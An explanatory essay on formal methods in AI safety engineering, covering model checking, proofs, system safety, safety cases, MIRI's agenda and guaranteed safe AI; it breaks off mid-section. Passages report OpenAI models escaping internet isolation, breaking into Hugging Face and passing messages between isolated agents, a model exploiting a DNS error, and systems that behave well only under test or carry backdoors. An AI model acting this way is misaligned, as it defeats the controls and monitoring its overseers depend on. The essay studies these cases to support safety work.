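# Formal tools for AI safety engineering: what the term means and which problems they target

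## What a formal guarantee is

AI safety engineering is a research programme for designing safety into AI systems and justifying it by technical argument. Researchers state what a system must not do, then build it so that other people can check the reasons for believing it will not. Their formal tools are mathematical definitions, theories, algorithms and programs for stating or establishing facts about how a system behaves. Some of these tools concern the reasoning of an idealised agent that nobody has built, and others concern the software in a particular car or aircraft.

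A formal guarantee is the strongest result a formal tool can give. It is a proof that a given condition holds in every behaviour that a given mathematical model of the system allows.

### A heater controller

Engineers often describe a system by its states and the transitions between them. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, define the state as a summary of everything in the past that can affect how the system reacts from now on. A transition takes the system from one state to the next.

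One example is an electric heater in a nursery, adapted from the thermostat in the same textbook. The state consists of the room temperature, in whole degrees Celsius, and the heater's setting, on or off. Every ten minutes, the room warms by one degree under cloud or two in sunshine if the heater is on, and cools by one degree if it is off. The controller then reads the thermometer. It switches the heater on at 18 degrees or below, switches it off at exactly 22, and otherwise leaves the setting alone. The day begins at 18 degrees with the heater on.

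A rule that fixes an action for each state is a policy. More generally, a policy maps what an agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. The model consists of the starting state and the transitions, with the policy built in. For AI systems, the important part of the model is usually the part that describes what is outside the machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings a world model.

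The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. In the nursery example, it is that the temperature never exceeds 23 degrees. Specialists in formal methods call this a safety property because any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. The word "safety" has a wider meaning elsewhere in AI.

A designer could instead give the controller something to aim at. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome *o* is:

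EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Suppose the room is at 22 degrees, the chance of sun is one in ten, and the designer has scored 23 degrees at 10 points, 21 degrees at 5 and 24 degrees at −20. Leaving the heater on has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and switching it off scores 5. A policy that maximises expected utility therefore leaves the heater on, and one time in ten the room goes over the limit. Averaging lets a likely good outcome outweigh an unlikely bad one, whereas a specification that the bad outcome must never happen rules it out, however unlikely it is. This difference matters whenever someone tries to combine theories of ideal agents, which mostly use expected utility, with program verification, which mostly uses specifications.

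A tester might check the original controller, which turns the heater off at exactly 22 degrees, against the specification on three kinds of day. On a cloudy day, the temperature climbs through 18, 19, 20 and 21 to 22, the heater goes off, the room cools back to 18 and the cycle repeats. On a sunny day, the readings are 18, 20 and 22, and on a day that clears after twenty minutes they are 18, 19, 20 and 22. The heater goes off at 22 each time, so the controller passes all three tests.

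The alternative is to list the starting state, then every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, until there are no new states or the specification fails.

| State | Next state under cloud | Next state in sun |
|---|---|---|
| 18, on | 19, on | 20, on |
| 19, on | 20, on | 21, on |
| 20, on | 21, on | 22, off |
| 21, on | 22, off | 23, on |
| 22, off | 21, off | 21, off |
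| 21, off | 20, off | 20, off |
| 20, off | 19, off | 19, off |
| 19, off | 18, on | 18, on |
| 23, on | **24, on** | **25, on** |

The last row shows a fault in the rule. If ten minutes of cloud come before the sun, the temperature goes 18, 19, 21, 23. Because it skips 22, the heater stays on, and the next step breaks the limit. The rule should turn the heater off at "22 or above" instead of "exactly 22". With that change, the state "23, on" becomes "23, off", and the room then cools to 22. The search ends with nine reachable states, none above 23 degrees.

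A day has 144 ten-minute steps, each cloudy or sunny, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sequences (about 2 × 10⁴³), far too many to test. But under the repaired controller, the system only enters nine states, whatever the sequence, and these are easy to check.

Computer scientists call this method model checking. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, describe it as a brute-force search that either confirms the property for the model or returns a counterexample, a path from the starting state to the violation. The search can also run out of memory, which is common for realistic systems. At the time, tools that listed states one by one could handle 10⁸ to 10⁹ of them, and cleverer representations could handle far more on particular problems. Model checking also exposed five previously unknown errors in a module of the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing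 missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and it caused a deadlock in flight, 96 million kilometres from Earth.

If the tester had tossed a coin for the weather at each step in the nursery example, each warm-up would have had a 5 in 16 chance of exposing the fault, and a few simulated days would almost certainly have exposed it. Random tests work well when faults are common, but badly when faults are rare and there are many possibilities. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years, and any feasible sample would have been a negligible fraction. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". But if a function has finitely many inputs,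 testing every one amounts to a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

### Proofs and proof checkers

A proof by induction can cover infinitely many states at once, so it works even when there are too many to list. For the repaired controller, the claim to prove is that the room is at 21 degrees or lower whenever the heater is on, and at 23 or lower whenever it is off. The claim is true at the start. If it is true now and the heater is on, the room warms by at most two degrees, to 23 at most. If the room has reached 22 or 23, the controller switches the heater off; otherwise the room is still at 21 or lower. If the claim is true now and the heater is off, the room cools, and the heater comes on again only at 18 or below. So the claim stays true after every transition, and it implies the specification. The same argument covers a morning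 that begins at 5 degrees or at −40, with no new table.

That was an informal proof, and a reader has to follow it and agree. *Formal Proof* (Harrison, 2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed repertoire of steps, so that checking it is purely mechanical. A program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms by one of the permitted rules.

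Much of the appeal of formal methods comes from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The program that searches for a proof can be very large and full of faults, because a bad proof will fail the check. Only the checker needs to be trustworthy, and *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* says it should be small, simple, readable, and based on well-understood principles. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code can be enough. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains a further protection called the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof system meets if a small separate program can check its proofs. Someone who distrusts the supplier of a proof can then write their own checker. Checkers can still have bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrated one that let Lean, a widely used proof system, accept a forged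 proof that 0 = 1. A fix was available within days of the bug's discovery.

A verification method is sound if it never declares that a property holds when it does not, and complete if it can establish the property whenever it does hold. Declaring a controller safe after three passed tests is not sound, as the nursery example showed. Exhaustive search of a finite model is both sound and complete, given enough memory. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. For example, a faster search might track the temperature but ignore the heater's setting. It would have to allow for the room warming from 23 degrees to 25, so it could never approve the repaired controller, even though that controller is safe. Safety engineers usually accept incompleteness because it means losing some good designs, whereas an unsound method may miss the fault they were looking for.

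### Where a correct proof can mislead

A proof shows that a mathematical model meets a mathematical specification, but whether the real system behaves as intended depends on more than that. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code connecting the proved part to the network and disk. In more than eight months they found none in the proved protocols, which is impressive because mature unverified systems have many bugs of that kind. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the results are what we would expect if proofs prevent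 bugs only in the parts of a system they cover.

The specification may be wrong. A controller that never switches the heater on satisfies "never above 23 degrees" even if the baby freezes, and a checker will report no error because nobody specified that the room must also be warm. More subtly, IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could break exactly-once execution while the proof remained correct. Baier and Katoen distinguish verification, which checks whether the design meets the stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether those are the right requirements. Mathematics settles only verification. Writing requirements formally does at least help people notice bad ones. When a team formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol, they found that 55 per cent of the informal originals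 were inconsistent.

The model may also be wrong. The nursery model allows only whole degrees, but a real room can be at 21.9 degrees. The repaired controller still leaves the heater on at that temperature, and ten minutes of sun then bring the room to 23.9, which is too hot even though the proof is valid. Chapar failed in much the same way. Its algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets, and a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old. To deal with the imperfect arithmetic of computers, Dijkstra had already proposed stating, as axioms, exactly the properties on which the proof relies. That does not make the assumptions true, but it lists them so that someone can check them.

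Finally, what engineers build may differ from what they modelled. Suppose a programmer has the controller take a reading only every twenty minutes to save the thermometer's battery. After a reading of 21, the room can now pass 23 and reach 25 before the next reading. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes gaps between specification and code as prevalent and attributes many of them to optimisations that the specification leaves out. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the protocol treats one action as a single indivisible step, but the code carries it out as several operations running at the same time. A model of the protocol alone cannot show what happens when those operations interleave.

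Baier and Katoen give a small example of the danger. One process subtracts 1 from a number *x* whenever *x* is above 0, and another resets *x* to 0 whenever it reaches 200. If each process tests and changes *x* in a single step, *x* can never become negative. If the test and the change are separate steps, the first process can test *x* at 200, the second can reset it to 0, and the first can then subtract 1, leaving *x* at −1.

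The layers below a verified program can also differ from the model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran 105 million tests on a compression program with machine-checked proofs. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on.

### Learned systems

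All of this is harder when the policy comes from training. The heater's designer chose the number 22 for a reason and wrote it in a line of text, which could be corrected when the rule proved faulty. A neural network has no such line. It multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, combines the results and repeats this through many layers, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The equivalent of the 22 may be spread over thousands of weights, and nobody wrote down what each part should do. Dijkstra held that no one can convincingly demonstrate the correctness of a mechanism while treating it as a black box, and a large network is close to being one even for an engineer who can read every weight. Engineers usually manage a long proof by splitting the system into parts and proving something about each, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many AI components have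 no formal specification. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but they cannot write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show one. Testing does not provide a guarantee either. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Anyone who wants a guarantee must either derive it from the weights or treat the network as untrusted and check its outputs.

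## What "AI safety engineering" means

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "AI safety engineering" for an alternative to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines could make moral judgements. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) argued against letting machines make ethical decisions or giving them rights. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even if they redesigned themselves many times.

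### AI as a product

Yampolskiy explained the term in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). While a machine ethicist tries to build a machine that can judge right and wrong, a safety engineer treats an AI system like any other product and asks, "Does the system strictly follow formal specifications?" A kettle's maker, for example, has to ensure that it switches off when the water boils, but doesn't have to give it a sense of right and wrong.

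Yampolskiy argued that machines should not make moral judgements, because people who gave up that authority might never get it back and would have no way to punish or reward a machine for its decisions. The main example in the interview is a fully autonomous military drone, which would have to decide which people are enemies who deserve to die. Yampolskiy preferred a drone that can search for targets by itself but needs a person to decide whether to fire.

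The analogy works best for products with narrow jobs. A kettle maker can list most of the ways kettles hurt people, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant cannot do the same, because users will ask for things that nobody predicted. A product can also follow its specification and still do harm, like the heater that never switches on.

### Rules or values

Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox expanded the chapter into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article about machines far more intelligent than people. They wrote that "simple constraints on behavior have no value" against such machines. They argued that no set of rules covers every situation, and that a machine cleverer than the people who wrote the rules will find the gaps. Laws and punishments would not help either if the machine could evade monitoring and overpower the state.

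Their alternative was to give the machine goals that favour people, and to prove that it keeps those goals. As the field's grand challenge, they proposed developing a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human involvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof that it and its next upgrade were safe, and outsiders could check the proof.

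They did not know how to do this. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. An AI might therefore be unable to show that a successor using the same reasoning was safe. Yampolskiy and Fox were more hopeful about a machine's goals, which they expected it to protect. In an example they quoted from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. By the same argument, a machine with harmful goals would protect those too, so its designers would have to get the goals right before it became powerful.

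This proposal brings back much of machine ethics, because somebody would still have to decide what the machine should value, even though Yampolskiy and Fox did not want it to deliberate about right and wrong. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) addresses that question. It recommends theories based on ideal preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer.

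In the interview, Yampolskiy was more pessimistic, saying that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and nobody should build them. Yampolskiy argued that programmers cannot write down human values because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if programmers could, Yampolskiy expected limits on verification to prevent anyone from proving that a more intelligent, self-modifying machine would keep following those values. The best anyone could hope for was a proof that the machine would probably obey some fixed constraints. Yampolskiy did not expect the world to refrain from building such machines, so safety engineering could only delay the trouble. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) later set the field's goal at zero successful attacks on a system's safety mechanisms, and called that goal unachievable.

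Muehlhauser thought the two approaches were complementary. Engineering constraints might be enough for the limited AIs of the time, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would also have to want what people want. Without demanding certainty, he asked whether designers could make the risk small enough to be worth taking, especially if others were about to run less safe machines.

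The two also disagreed about whether a machine would keep the goals it started with. Yampolskiy pointed to people who grow up wanting to serve God and later reason their way out of it. Muehlhauser replied that a rational agent judges everything by its own goals, so it has no reason to dismiss a basic goal as irrational. Humans, he said, are not agents of that kind. This is a good reply for idealised agents, but Muehlhauser conceded that the first powerful AIs might not be built that way. Today's neural networks, whose goals nobody wrote down, may well not be idealised agents either.

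Yampolskiy is right that engineers cannot make AI safe if safety means certainty. They cannot make aircraft or chemical plants safe in that sense either, but people have found ways to make both much safer.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, is a leading figure in system safety, the engineering tradition that grew up around such machinery. In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019), she defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, which may be pollution or a failed mission as well as a death.

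In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson calls safety "a system property, not a component property". The essay *System safety engineering* (2014) explains that accidents rarely come from the failure of a single part, and more often from several parts interacting in a way nobody intended. For example, the nursery heater that takes a reading only every twenty minutes overheats the room even though the thermometer is accurate, the heater works and the controller follows its rule. More reliable parts would not prevent this. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), Leveson therefore asks engineers to focus less on preventing component failures and more on enforcing constraints on what the whole system does.

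Engineers find those constraints through hazard analysis. In Leveson's version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the nursery, the loss is harm to the baby, and the hazard is a room that is too hot or too cold. The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. The controller switches the heater, the thermometer sends readings to the controller, the parents can override the controller, and the manufacturer can change its program.

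Next, the analysts ask how each command could be dangerous. A command can be missing when the system needs it, present when it should not be, too early or too late, or stopped too soon or applied too long. For the command "heater off", the dangers include no command at 23 degrees, a command in a freezing room, a command that arrives ten minutes late and a heater that stays off all night. Finally, the analysts look for causes, such as a thermometer next to a draughty window.

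This produces a list of constraints that can become the specification. It would have exposed the gap in "never above 23 degrees", because the analysts would have considered a cold room as well as a hot one. Sometimes it also shows that the designer can remove the hazard. If the heater is too weak to warm the room past 23 degrees, nobody needs to prove that its controller prevents overheating. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* extends the same analysis beyond the equipment to operations, management and workplace culture.

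Traditional hazard analysts mostly look for faults and misunderstandings, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about a component that looks for gaps. Engineers at OpenAI faced both problems in July 2026. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models had found that they could use an internal service for importing software packages as a route to the internet and as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. An engineer who inspected the service by itself could easily have missed the danger, which came from what the agents could do with it.

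### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its authors divide the main claim into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. For the nursery, the main claim might be that the room will never get dangerously hot. That depends on at least four others:

- The control rule keeps the modelled room at 23 degrees or below.
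- The real room never warms by more than two degrees in ten minutes.
- The thermometer is accurate.
- The installed program does what the rule says.

The proof in the previous section supports only the first claim. The others need measurements, calibration records and an inspection of the code. A safety case can therefore include a formal proof and also address the assumptions the proof leaves open. But no proof checker can verify the whole argument, so human reviewers have to judge whether the evidence is good and whether any claim is missing.

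OpenAI took up the idea as a long-term goal in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had already borrowed methods from those two industries, and recommended managing risks before the final training run, when doing so is less of a burden.

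OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not yet ready to meet its own standards.

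OpenAI uses four layers of protection. It trains models to behave as intended, restricts what they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors behaviour. During research, according to 日本時事新聞, it relies mainly on restriction and monitoring because it cannot yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Yampolskiy and Fox instead recommended relying on the machine's goals for superhuman machines, because they expected constraints to fail.

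An incident on 20 September tested this approach. A research model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. The company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. After one layer failed, another caught the problem, as the design intended, but two and a half hours is a long time for a capable model to have even limited internet access.

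OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and output from frontier research models also stops if the central system becomes unavailable. These are engineering claims in the ordinary sense, because someone can start a job, tell it to halt and time how long the output takes to stop.

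Yampolskiy and Fox regarded confinement as a stopgap, and described a much stricter form of it. Operators would ask the AI only questions with a fixed set of answers that people could check without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The AI picks which to try first. Its answer carries only a bit or so of information for each option, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and if the advice is bad, the scientist loses three years. These restrictions make the system much less useful. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, use new models that can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

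### Standards and the academic agenda

No single standard defines a safe AI system. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a US workshop, lists separate efforts for cars, medical devices, aircraft and AI in general. These efforts vary in strictness. Under UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, the developer is expected to present a safety case. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary. For aviation, the report lists an agreed taxonomy and a roadmap from the US regulator, both of which are steps toward a certification standard.

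The international document closest to this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI and functional safety. Functional safety concerns functions that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as automatic emergency braking. The document covers using AI within these functions, using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and using AI to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

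ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could meet all of them without having a strong argument about what a particular model will do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the standard as one influence on the company's approach.

The workshop's participants wanted researchers to make safety a design objective from the start, alongside accuracy. They asked what safety means in a given application, how to build it into learning algorithms, how to check for it and how to defend it against attack. They found three main meanings. Safety can concern the states a system enters (for example, a car never exceeds the speed limit), its resistance to adversaries, or its effects on the people who deal with it, including whether they can understand its limitations. Safety also depends on context, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does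 less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Alur and colleagues acknowledged the familiar limits of testing and formal verification. They also pointed out that statistical methods, which handle uncertainty better, can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. A program that monitors a running system often has no independent way to determine the right answer. The participants also worried that designers who overestimate the worst case could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe, as when a car causes crashes by braking hard at every shadow.

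### A working definition

Work counts as AI safety engineering if it helps establish, test or refute a definite claim about what an AI system will not do, using reasons that others can check. The claim may be about one system or a whole class of designs, and the reasons must come from how the system works or behaves.

**Red-teaming a chatbot** means attacking it on purpose to find its failures. It counts as AI safety engineering when the testers have a claim to test and someone uses the results. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its own models try to break out of their restricted environments, which tests the claim that they cannot get out. A single escape refutes the claim, while repeated failures support it only for attackers about as capable as those models. Alur and colleagues describe red-teaming as the start of defence. Collecting embarrassing chatbot replies does not count if it tests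 no claim and leads to no repair.

**A theorem about a toy agent** also counts, although nobody will build the agent. Suppose someone proves that an idealised agent with certain goals always lets its operators switch it off. The theorem is a checkable claim about a class of designs, and it gives engineers sufficient conditions for that behaviour. It provides no assurance about a real system until someone shows that the system meets those conditions, which may be harder than proving the theorem if the system is a large neural network.

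**The drone that needs a human decision to fire** counts as AI safety engineering, but engineers have to state the requirement carefully. "The drone never fires without a person's approval" is a specification, and they can check whether any path through the software leads to firing without an approval signal. Hazard analysis would reveal further problems. A school bus may arrive between the approval and the shot, so the approval should expire. An operator with two seconds to look at a blurred image may approve everything. Yampolskiy admitted that the real situation is less clear-cut than the example. A correct approval mechanism also does not settle the moral and legal question of whether anyone should fire at all.

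**A licensing law** is policy rather than AI safety engineering. It may forbid a company to release a model without a safety case. This may lead to a lot of safety engineering, but the law itself works by giving people duties and penalties, and it provides no reason to believe that a particular model is safe. The review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, which could restrict or ban some AI research, are policy for the same reason.

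This boundary is narrower than Leveson's, since system safety treats management and culture as part of the control structure. Including them makes sense because the 35-second halt at OpenAI is useful only if someone is authorized and willing to order it. A safety case should therefore state who can order a halt, and it can cite records of drills as evidence that they do order it. How a government should make companies appoint such people is a matter for policy.

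Engineers rely on policy and moral philosophy to decide which harms matter, whose interests count and how much risk is acceptable, because a proof cannot settle these questions. In the nursery example, someone who knows about babies has to set the limit of 23 degrees. If that person changes it to 22, the engineer changes the rule and proves the new claim by the same method. A general-purpose AI needs far more input of this kind, and most of it is not numerical.

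## Two kinds of formal tool and the arguments for them

Probability theory and model checking are formal tools with different uses. Probability theory defines good reasoning under uncertainty. A weather forecaster can use it to work out how much a falling barometer should raise the chance of rain, but the theory does not show that a particular forecasting program is correct. Model checking can show that a heater controller meets its specification, but only after someone has chosen the specification and described the room.

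Some researchers in AI safety engineering want theories that define a problem precisely, such as how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. Others want verification methods, which give a checkable guarantee about a particular system.

### MIRI's search for missing theories

MIRI, the institute that Muehlhauser ran, wanted theories, and once described its mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". It planned to break the problem of aligning AI with human interests into simpler subproblems, develop the mathematics of each, and then use the results in engineering.

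Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that mattered for making AI safe as well as capable, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. An automated engineer with poor vision could still help improve computer vision, but people should not rely on an AI that might deceive its programmers to design one that won't.

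Soares and Fallenstein left program verification off the list mainly because "a vibrant community" was already studying it, though they considered it crucial for extremely reliable programs.

To find the missing theories, MIRI asked which problems would remain unsolved even if they were much easier, for example if computers had unlimited power. Such a computer could learn to maximise any score it receives from outside. It would treat every possible program as a hypothesis about where the score comes from, discard those that conflict with its observations, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. Then it would choose the actions with the highest predicted score. This method is hopelessly slow in practice, but programmers know how to write it down. When the goal concerns things in the world instead of a score, such as making diamonds (MIRI's example), they could not write even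 a hopelessly slow version. MIRI worked on problems like that and left other AI researchers to speed up solutions already known in principle.

### The argument that theory must come first

MIRI's argument begins with the claim that a powerful search often reaches its goal in a way its designers did not foresee. There is plenty of evidence for this claim. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best, to find a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One resulting circuit did not use the capacitors that human designers rely on. Instead, its tracks acted as a radio receiver, and it amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Similarly, OpenAI's models turned a service for importing software into a message board.

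MIRI argues that testing cannot rule out such surprises. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs on a simulated board, they would have simulated only the features they thought relevant, which would not have included radio reception. MIRI therefore considers testing essential but not sufficient for a superintelligent system, whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

That conclusion is right, but the oscillator is an awkward example for people who favour formal methods. A simple physical test in a room with no computers would have exposed the problem, because the oscillation would have stopped. A proof about the simulated board would have missed it for the same reason the simulated test did. MIRI answers that designers also need to understand how the search works. Someone who realised that the algorithm rewarded any oscillating output, whatever its source, would at least have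 known that the circuit might depend on its surroundings.

The last step of the argument is that people should know how to solve a problem in principle before they trust a practical solution. MIRI's main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from any other. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe's argument was wrong. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly. It would list every possible move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it would work backwards from the final positions, marking each earlier position as won, lost or drawn.

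No computer can list all those games, but the full tree defines what a practical program estimates when it searches a few moves ahead and evaluates who is winning. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar definition for AI in general. They thought that confidence in a system required knowing precisely what problem it was meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. The second question couldn't be answered until someone built the system, so they worked on the first.

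Chess shows that a theory can come decades before the technology and still be useful. MIRI also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed the theory of computation before there were modern computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of paradoxes. But these are all successes, and a fair count would include failed attempts to develop foundations and machines that worked before anyone understood them. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that practice has often come before theory.

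Chess also has fixed rules and three possible results. General intelligence may have no ideal form for practical systems to approximate, and may just be a large collection of learned tricks, as human intelligence perhaps is. A defender of MIRI can reply that the tricks must be good for something, and that anyone who cannot say what they are good for, even assuming unlimited computing power, is still confused about the problem.

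A more serious difficulty is that Poe and Shannon disagreed about whether a machine could play chess, not whether anyone could trust it. If the chess example carried over to AI, developers would have needed the missing theories to build capable systems, but they did not. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Soares and Fallenstein had foreseen that people might build powerful AI from methods they barely understood, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it. Their argument therefore requires theory to be necessary for safety even though it is unnecessary for capability, and the chess example does not support that.

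Other critics argue that safety theory and capability have to develop together. Engineers knew the basic laws of physics before they built long bridges and fast aircraft, but they had to experiment to learn how real materials and airflow behave. Theorists with no working system to study may also pick the wrong problems. But nobody should design a jumbo jet without knowing any physics, and it would be reckless to wait for a dangerous prototype before starting safety research. These are good reasons to start theory early, but not to do theory alone. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein could say that most practical alignment work was hardly possible without working designs to study. Researchers can now experiment on very capable systems, so that reason for focusing on theory is much weaker.

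### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI made this theoretical work, which it called agent foundations, its main focus in 2013. In 2017, it turned to more engineering-heavy research, and by the end of 2020 Soares said this newer effort had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction, and had become slightly more hopeful that governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

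The agent foundations team left that June to work independently. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI now says on its *Research* page that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, "had gone too slowly". It still does some alignment research, but MIRI (2025) budgeted only about $2.3 million of a projected $8 million for research in 2026, and that research budget included much of its work on governance.

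None of this refutes the argument that theory must come first. MIRI concluded that an understanding of superintelligence would come too late, not that engineers could make it safe without understanding it. If both that conclusion and the original argument are correct, it makes sense to try to delay the technology.

The outcome does count against MIRI's earlier optimism. MIRI had hoped to give programmers the means to inspect a superhuman search process before they ran it, and it expected its theories to be useful whatever form AI took. Its researchers proved some interesting theorems, including one about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, but they did not produce a way to inspect a large neural network. The historical examples had made finishing the foundations in time look easier than it was.

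It is harder to say whether the programme was impossible or just small. At one point MIRI had three researchers. One reader of the strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever attempted original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Sudden progress of that kind is possible, but nobody can plan when it will happen. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities and wanted researchers to use their experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

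### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that testing is enough, but they propose verification methods. They want developers of powerful AI to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already must for their products, and to quantify the remaining risk.

Tests can provide such numbers, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that fails exactly that often on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. About three million miles without an intervention would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars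 as they get used to them.

The assumptions become harder to defend as AI becomes more capable. A system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Someone might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find. Powerful AI will also change the world it operates in, so developers should expect situations that their tests did not cover.

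Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but as engineers learned more about structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, had already made the same comparison in a talk that MIRI quoted. He said that civil engineers don't call their work "building bridges that don't fall down", because everyone takes that part for granted.

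The figures are striking, but besides theory, engineers also got better materials, building codes and regular inspections, and they learned a lot from the bridges that fell. The comparison is therefore good evidence against relying on trial and error alone, but weak evidence that engineers can do the theory first. It also involves both kinds of formal tool. Structural mechanics is a theory of how loads and materials behave, and engineers use it to check whether a particular bridge will stand.

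For AI, the proposed check has three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. A guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these parts produce together. The formal definition treats the system itself as a policy, π, and defines each part as a mathematical function:

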